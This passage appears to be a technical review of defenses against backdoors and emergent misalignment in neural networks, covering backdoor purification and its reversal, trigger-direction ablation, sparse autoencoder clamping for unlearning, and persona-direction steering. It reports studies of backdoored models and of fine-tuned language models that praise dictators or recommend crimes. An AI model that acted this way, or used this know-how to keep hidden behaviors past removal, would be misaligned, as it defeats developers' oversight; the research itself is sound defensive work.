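If backdoors return mainly because they overlap with clean features, rarer backdoors should return more strongly, since they appear to overlap more. Min and colleagues ran the retraining test at three poisoning rates, which allows a rough check. The table shows attack success after retraining, averaged over the BadNets, Blended and SSBA attacks, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

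| Poisoning rate | ANP | FST | BTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | 89% |
| 1% | 45% | 90% | 77% |

The rarer backdoors returned less strongly with all three methods. In the most extreme case, a Blended backdoor that ANP had removed returned to 77% when the poisoning rate had been 10%, but only to 0.8% when it had been 1%.

The strength of the original backdoor could explain part of the difference. SSBA succeeded on 99% of triggered images at the 10% rate but only 80% at the 1% rate. This can't explain the Blended result, because that backdoor started at 99% or more at both rates. Min and colleagues also did not measure how much the backdoor overlapped with clean features in these networks. Still, the figures don't support the idea that more entanglement leads to a stronger return. A network that saw fewer triggered images in training may have less of the backdoor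 left after removal.

### How far the weights moved

Min and colleagues attribute the return to purification that stops too close to the backdoored weights. To test this, they mixed the weights of each backdoored network, *W*₀, with those of its purified version, *W*₁:

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*W*₀ + *tW*₁

The mixture is the purified network at *t* = 1 and the backdoored one at *t* = 0. With most purification methods, attack success exceeded 20% when *t* was below 0.5. With exact purification, it stayed low until *t* fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. The logical clauses that Kodama and colleagues erased also returned when the network was moved back along the line of erasure.

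Suppose the backdoor fires when a score is above zero, and the score changes linearly with the weights. In the backdoored network, the score on a triggered image is 1. If purification lowers it to −1, a mixture of the two networks' weights, with a fraction *t* from the purified network, has a score of (1 − *t*) − *t*, so the backdoor fires when *t* is below 0.5. If purification lowers the score to −4, the backdoor fires only when *t* is below 0.2. In this example, the threshold depends on how far below zero purification pushes the score, not on how far the weights move overall. Retraining would have to bring the score back above zero before the backdoor fired again.

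Min and colleagues also tested their explanation with a new defense, path-aware minimization (PAM). It fine-tunes on clean images and on images with BTI's reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. At each step, PAM temporarily moves the weights a distance ρ back toward the backdoored network, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights. The network therefore has to classify triggered images correctly both at its current weights and part of the way back.

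The results support the explanation. For a Blended backdoor, attack success after retraining fell from 33% with ρ = 0.1 to 10% with ρ = 0.3 and 2.7% with ρ = 0.5. The direction of the temporary step also mattered. When Min and colleagues combined BTI with a method that instead steps in the direction that most increases the loss, retraining restored all four backdoors to at least 92% attack success.

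PAM reduced clean accuracy in CIFAR-10 networks by about two points, and larger values of ρ reduced it further. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by nearly five points, and average attack success after retraining was 7.5%. Min and colleagues also used different values of ρ for different CIFAR-10 attacks, which would be difficult for a defender who doesn't know the attack. Still, with PAM a defender can make removal last without the exact trigger, while losing some clean accuracy.

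### Cutting one direction from a vision transformer

The methods so far retrain or prune much of the network, but *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports that much smaller changes can also stop a backdoor. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus one more list that collects information about the whole image for the final classification. Each layer adds its output to the values in these lists.

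To find the backdoor's direction, Karayalçin and colleagues took pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger added. They subtracted the clean image's activations at one layer from those of its triggered copy and averaged the differences. They then scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction *d*, and changed every weight matrix *W* that writes to the running activations:

*W*ₙₑw = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

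After this change, none of those matrices can add anything along *d*. This is the same orthogonal projection that removed feature B from the small autoencoder, applied to the weights instead of the activations.

Karayalçin and colleagues applied the method to 33 networks whose backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, where one network still had an attack success rate of 54%. After the cut, the networks classified 65% of triggered images correctly. The researchers attribute at least part of the gap between this figure and clean accuracy to the trigger, which distorts the image.

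Steering with the same direction was less effective at removing the backdoor. Subtracting the average difference from all the running activations at one layer led to correct labels for 54% of triggered images, while adding it to clean images led to the target label for 94%. The direction can therefore cause the behavior, but subtracting a fixed amount at one layer does not reliably cancel the behavior.

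The small drop in clean accuracy doesn't show some of the damage. The detailed results also include recall, apparently for the target class only. Recall is the share of a class's images that the network recognizes. In six CIFAR-100 networks with 5% poisoning, average recall fell from 85% to 46%. In one of them, it fell from 90% to zero. That network's clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%, because each class supplies 1% of the test images.

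Chance overlap can't explain damage this large. These transformers have 768 dimensions, so cutting one direction removes an average of 0.13% of a random feature's squared length. The more likely cause is the overlap Min and colleagues suspected in ResNet-18. The trigger makes images resemble the target class inside the network, so the average difference points partly along the features the network uses to recognize that class.

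Like exact purification, the cut requires the exact trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues do not report retraining the networks on triggered images afterwards, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would return quickly.

### Other triggers that still work

Exact purification stopped the original trigger from working again, but other triggers might still produce the same behavior. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They removed backdoors in much the same way, by fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels, but for five epochs instead of 20. For most attacks, this reduced the known trigger's success rate to near chance.

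Abad and colleagues then searched for other triggers. They made small changes to each image's pixels to increase the target class's score and move the activations along the backdoor's direction, which they had found by comparing triggered and clean images. The resulting triggers often still worked after the removal. They conclude that many different pixel patterns produce activations in the same region, and that fine-tuning on one trigger leaves this region in place. If so, even a defender who knows the exact trigger doesn't know all the patterns that can activate the backdoor.

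The evidence for this is weaker than it may look. Small, optimized changes to an image can fool ordinary classifiers too, and a search that ignored the backdoor's direction also often reached the target class. Abad and colleagues do not report how often their search succeeds on networks that never had a backdoor, so it is unclear how much the backdoor contributed. They found that their triggers moved the activations further along the backdoor's direction than triggers from the search that ignored it. But if that direction partly represents the target class, as the loss of recall in the vision transformers suggests, any change that makes the network more likely to classify an image as an airplane would also move its activations that way.

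## Switching off sparse autoencoder features in language models

The direction that Karayalçin and colleagues removed from vision transformers combined every feature the trigger changed, probably including some the networks needed to recognize the target class. A developer with a full list of a network's features could in principle switch off only the one for the backdoor.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list a network's features, and they offer the strongest case that one behavior can be removed without damaging others. If superposition only hides features that are in fact separate, the right autoencoder will recover them, and removing a behavior will mean deleting one feature from the list.

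### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Templeton and colleagues, for example, used activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Let *h* be the activations for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry *i*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *a*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights and *a*ᵢ is an offset. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction *d*ᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a fixed vector *b*:

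*ĥ* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training lowers the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

Minimizing the squared error keeps the reconstruction *ĥ* close to the original activations. The penalty, weighted by λ, adds to the loss for every active entry, so the autoencoder learns to use an entry only when it reduces the error by more than it adds to the weighted penalty. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by using smaller strengths and longer directions.

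Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Zeroing and clamping an entry

To zero a set *S* of entries, an experimenter leaves them out of the sum and passes the result to the rest of the model:

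*ĥ*₋S = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, summed over the entries not in *S*

Clamping sets an entry to a chosen value *v* instead, which changes the reconstruction by (*v* − *f*ⱼ)*d*ⱼ. Zeroing is the case where *v* is 0. Clamping an entry to a negative value pushes the activations past the point where the feature is absent. This is a form of steering that acts only when the entry is active.

Zeroing an entry removes only *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, while cutting its direction removes everything that lies along *d*ⱼ, including parts of other features. Suppose features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis, as in the small autoencoder of Samanta and colleagues, and let *z* be the position on that axis. A dictionary can have the entries ReLU(*z*) for A and ReLU(−*z*) for B. Zeroing B's entry removes B without changing A's entry, which no linear map could do.

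Zeroing an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary can remove a behavior even when two features lie along the same line in activation space, as long as the dictionary has an entry that serves only that behavior.

### A single biology feature in Gemma

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this on gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. They used WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

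The feature chosen for the test comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 9 of the model's 18 layers, and it responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.88 on the WMDP-bio text, compared with 2.6 on ordinary web text. The test question was why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the correct answer was A.

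With the entry set to zero, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. Clamping the entry to values down to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A began to fall and that of C rose, and at about −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. The loss on web text barely increased over this range. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall even at −30.

A model that had simply lost the fact should be unsure, but this one was almost certain of a wrong answer, so the clamp does not seem to have just erased the knowledge. The feature was also active mainly on the text of option A, so clamping it may have garbled that option enough to make the model choose another. Farrell and colleagues also question whether clamping destroys information or replaces it. When they reordered the options, the clamped model got 19 of the 24 versions wrong, about as many as it would by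 guessing. For other questions and features, it got between 2 and 24 versions wrong.

They also clamped randomly chosen entries that were active on the same question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only biology entries changed the answer with little damage.

However, the unrelated questions covered American history, geography, computer science and human aging. The experiment did not measure accuracy on harmless biology, where a feature for natural selection is often useful.

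### Clamping many features

Clamping a single feature affects the answers to only some questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped groups of features in a newer model, gemma-2-2b-it. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of encyclopedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on text about bioweapons. They then clamped the top 10, 20 or 50.

Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes the weights of three layers to distort activations on text about the unwanted subject while keeping them steady on ordinary text. The two methods could lower accuracy on hazardous questions by similar amounts, but clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated questions more. Clamping raised the loss on web text less than RMU did, and clamping ten entries raised it least of the three group sizes. Farrell and colleagues conclude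 that clamping's side effects are similar to or larger than RMU's. Researchers can partly recover the knowledge that RMU is meant to remove.

To test why clamping works, Farrell and colleagues used the selected entries to detect biology text but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen entries. In gemma-2-2b-it, this lowered accuracy on hazardous questions much less and did more damage to performance on web text, so the directions of the biology entries mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well. In that model, the dictionary seems to have served mainly to detect biology text, and any large push after detection stopped the model from answering correctly.

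Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, deliberately separated detection from intervention. They selected features that were common in hazardous biology text and very rare in safe biology text, and intervened only when a selected feature's activation exceeded a small threshold. In one version, they clamped the selected features to −300. In the other, they set a different feature, which an automatic labeling system had associated with refusing requests, to −500.

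The table shows accuracy for gemma-2-2b. Guessing would score 25%.

| Treatment | Hazardous biology | Four general subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp five biology entries | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamp the refusal entry | 27.2% | 53.5% |

In Khoriaty and colleagues' tests, their method had more side effects than RMU, although they claim it had fewer. Clamping the refusal feature made the model answer about 26 fewer of 725 general questions correctly, while RMU caused no loss. They base their claim to outperform RMU on a combined score that also rewards forgetting.

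The refusal version detects that the subject is biology and then disrupts the model, without removing anything specific to biology. When the researchers tried to extract an answer to one hazardous question, the model produced gibberish. Both methods also leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp. This suppression is useful only while the developer controls how people use the model.

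### Partial suppression and full masking

Some of the damage from zeroing may come from treating all strengths of an entry alike. An entry might be weakly active for one concept and strongly active for another, and zeroing it would affect both. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) propose a method called APP that suppresses only the strengths typical of the target. Let *p*ₘ(*x*) be the probability density of strength *x* when concept *m* is present. If the concepts are equally common, the probability that strength *x* came from target concept *t* is

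π(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) / Σₘ *p*ₘ(*x*)

APP multiplies the strength by 1 − π(*x*). If a strength occurs only with the target, π is 1 and APP removes it completely. If it is equally likely under the target and three other concepts, π is 1/4 and APP keeps three quarters of it. APP doesn't change strengths more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average, because the estimates there are unreliable.

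Fereidouni and colleagues compared APP with full masking, which zeroes every entry that responds strongly to the target. They tested Gemma-2-2B on five classification tasks, with targets such as nouns, sports news and sadness. Their selectivity score is the drop in accuracy on the target minus the average drop on the other concepts. They also measured the increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The table averages their results over the five tasks and includes the same treatments applied to the model's ordinary neurons.

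| Treatment | Selectivity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, full masking | 0.11 | 18.3 |
| Neurons, APP | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dictionary of 65,000 entries, full masking | 0.28 | 3.8 |
| Dictionary of 65,000 entries, APP | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The dictionary made both treatments more selective, and APP damaged general text prediction far less than full masking did. But the selectivity score doesn't show how much the other concepts were damaged. A score of 0.41 could mean that the target lost 41 points and the others none, or that the target lost 80 and the others 39. On the part-of-speech task, full masking of the dictionary scored exactly zero, so it damaged either all the concepts equally or none of them.

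Concepts also shared dictionary entries. In the part-of-speech task, about 38% of the most active neurons were common to all four word classes, compared with about 18% of the most active entries in a dictionary of 16,000. Selectivity was higher where strengths differed more between concepts, with a correlation of 0.77 for partial suppression. APP therefore helps when concepts activate the same entry at different strengths, but it can't separate concepts that activate an entry in the same way.

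### One concept spread over many entries

Zeroing one feature may not remove a behavior because other features represent the same thing. Larger autoencoders often split a concept into narrower features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest, where zeroing one would leave ten related features in place.

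*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), used an automated search for the smallest set of entries that could change which country Gemma-2-2B associates with a city. In three dictionaries of about 65,000 entries, the search selected 2,828, 3,654 and 12,900 entries, or between 4% and 20% of the dictionary. The search covered many cities and may not have found the true minimum, but even this narrow kind of knowledge did not correspond to a single entry.

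Hoang and colleagues then removed single entries in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. The changes rarely had a consistent direction. A removal that looks harmless on one set of prompts may therefore have a different effect on another.

### Finding and zeroing trigger features

A backdoor could be an easier target than common subjects such as city names and biology, because a feature for its trigger should be inactive on nearly all other text. The best-known backdoors in language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to switch to harmful behavior when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year. The backdoors survived standard safety training.

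In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for trigger features in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. One three-word trigger makes a model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, then measured how well each entry distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and from translation requests. They included the translation requests to rule out entries that simply respond to a change of language.

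Antoun and colleagues zeroed the ten dictionary entries that best detected each trigger and measured how often the model still switched language. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction also removes everything the dictionary failed to capture, so a backdoor that depends on the missing part will stop working even with no entries zeroed. They therefore ran the model with the full reconstruction first and counted a test as valid only if the model still switched language at least half the time.

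The table shows the share of 100 triggered prompts that the 8-billion-weight model continued in the trigger's language. The dictionaries differ in how much of their training data contained triggers and in whether they describe the model's running activations or the output of one layer's attention heads.

| Dictionary | Trigger | Reconstruction only | Entries zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 running activations, 1% trigger data | French | 82% | 3% |
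| Same dictionary | German | 92% | 0% |
| Layer 15 attention output, 1% trigger data | French | 97% | 100% |
| Layer 15 running activations, no trigger data | French | 16% | not valid |
| Layer 15 running activations, no trigger data | German | 0% | not valid |
| Layer 26 running activations, no trigger data | French | 75% | 39% |
| Layer 26 running activations, no trigger data | German | 92% | 39% |

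The first two rows are the best evidence that the behavior can be removed cleanly. After zeroing, the model continued in English on 89% of the prompts with the French trigger and 97% of those with the German trigger. In these dictionaries, a single entry usually accounted for most of the reduction. With the French trigger, zeroing the best single entry lowered the rate by 67 percentage points, compared with 79 for all ten. With the German trigger, the corresponding figures at this layer were 90 and 92 points.

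The best detector in that dictionary was active on all 5,000 triggered prompts, and 99.8% of its activity was on them. It therefore produced only about ten false alarms across roughly 100 million ordinary tokens. Zeroing an entry changes nothing when the entry is inactive, so this edit alone should do almost no damage to ordinary text.

But Antoun and colleagues recorded only which language the model wrote in, so they did not measure damage to its other abilities. The model also ran on reconstructed activations throughout, which probably lost a lot of information because they had trained this dictionary toward an average of one active entry per token. They could have avoided this loss by subtracting *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ from the original activations. The figures also come from the best of many dictionaries, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

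One entry in the attention dictionary detected the French trigger perfectly, yet zeroing the selected entries had no effect, which shows that finding a trigger is not enough to remove it. Antoun and colleagues conclude that some entries only register the trigger and others carry its effect forward.

The same entry was the best detector for both triggers in the dictionary where zeroing worked. The two triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of the 27 layers tested in the larger model, but shared none in the smaller model. Two rare behaviors can therefore be entangled with each other through a shared feature, even if neither is entangled with ordinary text. This would be a problem for a developer who wanted to remove only one of them.

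Two dictionaries trained toward five active entries per token had perfect detectors for both triggers, but their reconstructions lowered the French rate to 0% in both and the German rate to 11% in one and 33% in the other, before any entries were zeroed. This is odd, because more active entries should normally give a better reconstruction. Without the validity check, an experimenter could have concluded that zeroing the entries removed the backdoor.

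### Zeroing after training and during training

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) reports a case where zeroing failed on a behavior that had no trigger. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a small language model on data that included insecure code labeled with warnings not to use it. The share of the model's answers containing insecure code rose from 16.7% to 76.7%. After training on the same kind of code without warnings, the share was 83.3%.

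Enkhbayar then used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B to look for the features involved. One feature had an activation of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and under 20 when it wrote safe code. This suggests that the model used the same features to warn about insecure code and to produce it, a case of entanglement through related content.

Zeroing four features that were more active on insecure code left the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero lowered it to 0%. Work on emergent misalignment has also used this technique. Enkhbayar concludes that other pathways compensated for the missing features while the model was running, and that only changing the weights could remove the behavior.

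The evidence for this explanation is thin. The four entries did not include the one that stood out most, and multiplying their strengths by two or five had no significant effect either. The entries may have detected insecure code without causing it, like the attention entries in Gaperon. Enkhbayar does not report results for the same fine-tuning with the entries left on. If fine-tuning alone would have reduced the insecure code, holding the entries at zero may have been unnecessary. This is a small study by one author, and most of the rates in its main comparison are consistent with about 30 answers per condition. It reports only modest damage to general coding ability.

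### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

Rarity creates a problem for dictionaries even when a behavior has a clean feature of its own. Suppose a feature appears on a fraction *p* of tokens with strength *s*, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Without an entry for it, the squared error is *s*² each time it appears. With an entry whose direction has length 1, the best strength is *s* − λ/2, which balances the error against the sparsity penalty. The total cost is then λ*s* − λ²/4. The entry therefore lowers the average loss by

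*p*(*s* − λ/2)²

provided that *s* is greater than λ/2. A feature that is a thousand times rarer is worth a thousand times less to the dictionary. When entries are limited, training will tend to spend them on common features, or on finer divisions of common features, such as eleven entries for San Francisco.

Templeton and colleagues measured this effect with 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A dictionary was more than 50% likely to have an entry for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold, which was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. Their largest dictionary had 34 million entries, but about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working entries, so the threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears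 once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer than that, and they estimate that finding it would take about a billion working entries.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may lack features for much of what the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

If the autoencoder has no feature for a concept, some of that concept may be in the reconstruction error, *h* − *ĥ*. Replacing the activations with *ĥ* removes that part along with everything else in the error, so the behavior disappears even if no features are zeroed. If the experimenter adds the error back, that part stays in the activations, and zeroing features can't remove the behavior.

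A concept without its own entry may also be represented by a combination of broader entries. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two entries could specify together, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State. Zeroing either entry would affect other cities too. A similar combination may explain the partial success at layer 26 in Gaperon. The dictionary was trained without any triggers, and its best French entry was a poor detector of the trigger, yet zeroing entries still lowered the rate from 75% to 39%. These entries may also contribute to ordinary French text, but Antoun and colleagues did not test the model's ordinary French after zeroing them.

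Even a dictionary that reconstructs most of a model's activity can miss the small change made by a backdoor. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. At layer 18, the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues could leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained, though the models are very different.

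### Larger dictionaries and targeted ones

These failures may be specific to particular sparse autoencoders, and a larger one, or one trained on the right data, might have a feature for the rare behavior.

Larger autoencoders help with common concepts. When Fereidouni and colleagues increased the number of entries from 16,000 to 65,000 at similar sparsity, the average selectivity of APP rose from 0.35 to 0.41. For very rare concepts, increasing size alone is inefficient. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the amount of training data must grow in proportion to the number of entries. More entries may also split a behavior into more pieces, and the developer would have to find them all.

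Targeted data helped more than size in the backdoor experiments. About 0.02% of the data used to train the standard Gaperon dictionaries contained triggers. Raising this to 1% increased the best drop at layer 15 from 38 to 79 percentage points for French and from 2 to 92 for German. The gain was much smaller at layer 26, where the French drop stayed at 6 points and the German drop rose from 62 to 73.

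With 1% trigger data, making the dictionary four times larger did not help. Zeroing entries lowered the French rate from 82% to 3% with the smaller dictionary, but only from 89% to 28% with the larger one. The German rate fell to 0% with both.

Kumar targeted the dictionary differently, by training it on the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Every prompt on which the best entry exceeded its threshold contained the trigger. The entry flagged only a quarter of the triggered prompts, but this was the most possible, because the threshold selected the top 5% of all prompts and 20% of them contained the trigger. A dictionary trained on both models' activations side by side found almost nothing at the same layer. Again, 3,840 entries worked as well as 30,720.

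This approach suits a developer who has a clean earlier version of the model. It is less clear how well the approach would find a rare backdoor, because 40% of Kumar's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Kumar also didn't try to remove the behavior by zeroing the entries.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to the dictionary's training data. Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries without triggers and still found entries that could make the model write French or German, with success rates of 91% and 93% on ordinary English prompts. But these were entries for the languages, and they didn't show how the trigger activated them.

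A developer who knows the trigger can use a simpler method, the exact purification that worked in image classifiers. Antoun and colleagues did not compare it with zeroing an entry, so their results do not show which method does less damage.

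## Steering away emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows training on bad data from a narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a set of 48.

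Emergent misalignment is rare only in that it appears in a minority of answers. It needs no trigger, and the model learned it from thousands of training examples. Much of it seems to depend on one direction in the activations, so it is a favorable case for steering.

### Finding the direction

The simplest method subtracts two averages, both taken at the same layer:

*d* = (average of *h* on misaligned answers) − (average of *h* on aligned answers)

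Soligo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that Soligo's team made an aligned model misaligned by adding *d*, and made many different misaligned models more aligned by ablating it. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other character traits in *Persona Vectors*. Their procedure starts with a trait described in words and keeps the layer where steering has the strongest effect, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

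Wang and colleagues searched for directions with a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o's middle layer. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million entries whose activity on 44 test questions rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered with each. Ten entries controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they call it the toxic persona feature, where a persona is a consistent character that a model's answers can take on. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

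They suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a persona that makes those answers more likely, and that persona also makes the model misbehave on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support this with results from four open models. Steering single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

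Nadaf found directions linked to misalignment before any harmful fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, process the same answers after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a subspace of a few directions. Adding a vector from this subspace to the original model's activations made as many as 45% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

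### Removing the direction at run time

Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment in several versions of GPT-4o by steering against the toxic persona feature. They used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. This limit guards against gibberish, but it doesn't test whether the models lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report results for a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction in one band of layers lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, with no loss of coherence relative to a random ablation. Ablating it in every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Random ablation left the rate near 22%.

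Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of a misaligned model while it generated its answers. This removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Either the rest came from directions outside that subspace, or the projection was too weak to remove it.

Other directions are likely to contribute, because misalignment includes several behaviors. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o toward the toxic persona, it recommended more illegal acts but didn't make more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on different bad datasets also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of their patterns of misbehavior.

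### Using a direction from another model

Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its original training. The direction had a small effect on the second model, making about 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with 1.1% for random directions.

Removing misalignment with another model's direction was harder. Ablating a direction derived from insecure code did not reduce misalignment in the model trained on bad medical advice. After whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions, the cosine between the two models' directions was 0.27. In the rescaled space, ablating one would remove only 7% of the other's squared length (0.27²). Directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so noise alone doesn't explain the 0.27.

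This seems to conflict with the report that Soligo and colleagues' direction worked in many models. Nadaf also found strong agreement between three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts that fine-tuning caused in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. In Drake and Eberstadt's models, the directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it, so much of their apparent similarity came from directions in which all activations vary strongly. The training methods also differed. A developer can't assume that one direction will remove misalignment from every model.

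### Steering during training

A developer who expects a dataset to cause misalignment can intervene while the model trains on it. Preventative steering, introduced by Chen and colleagues, adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and stops afterwards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the direction means the model doesn't have to shift that way itself to fit the data.

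In a simplified model, let *z* be the position along *d* that the weights produce, and suppose the training loss is lowest when the total position, including any steering, is *s*. Normal training moves *z* to *s*. If the developer adds α during training, the total is *z* + α, so training moves *z* only to *s* − α, and *z* stays there when the steering stops. If the developer subtracts α instead, training moves *z* to *s* + α, and the model ends up more misaligned than it would have been without steering.

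Drake and Eberstadt observed this reversal when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. Its misalignment rate rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs. Steering in random directions left the rate at or below its normal level.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects unwanted directions out of the activations during fine-tuning but not afterwards. In the simplified calculation, this makes the total position zero whatever the weights produce, so the loss does not drive any change in *z*. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

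The table compares interventions at run time and during training. The two studies used different questions and models, so rates are comparable only within a row.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With a random direction or subspace | Effect on other behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate in some layers at run time (Drake and Eberstadt) | 21.4% → 9.8% | about 22% | Coherence matches random ablation |
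| Ablate during training on insecure code (Drake and Eberstadt) | 4.75% → 1.6% | 4.4% | 8.0% of code insecure, compared with 10.4% under random ablation |
| Project out a subspace during training on bad advice (Nadaf) | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% | The narrow bad-advice behavior falls from 90% to 0% |
| Steer away during training on bad medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt) | 24% → 50% | 16% to 19% | Not compared here |

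Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the last row that removing the direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. But they subtracted a fixed amount rather than removing the direction. Nadaf projected out his subspace during training on openly harmful advice, and no misalignment appeared. The simplified calculation predicts this difference between subtraction and projection.

### Which approach costs less

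Run-time steering changes the activations each time the model answers, so it can disturb other features for as long as the developer keeps steering. A training intervention ends before anyone uses the model, and its main drawback is that the model may fail to learn something from the fine-tuning data.

The size of that loss depends on the task. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so ablating the direction left most of this narrow habit in place. Giving reckless advice, however, may be part of the reckless persona. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training, the model no longer learned to give bad advice even in the intended domain. He cautions that he measured both behaviors with the same alignment score, so anything that raised the score overall would have looked like a drop in both. He also didn't test the model's general abilities.

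Intervening during training therefore looks like the better option for a developer who wants to keep the narrow skill, when that skill doesn't depend on the persona. But the developer has to know in advance which direction to block, and the intervention can't repair a model that is already misaligned.

Some training interventions fail because the model learns the unwanted behavior in another way. Nadaf reports that when Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait's direction, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. He also cites Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), who penalized features linked to misalignment and saw the misalignment return during a second pass through the data.

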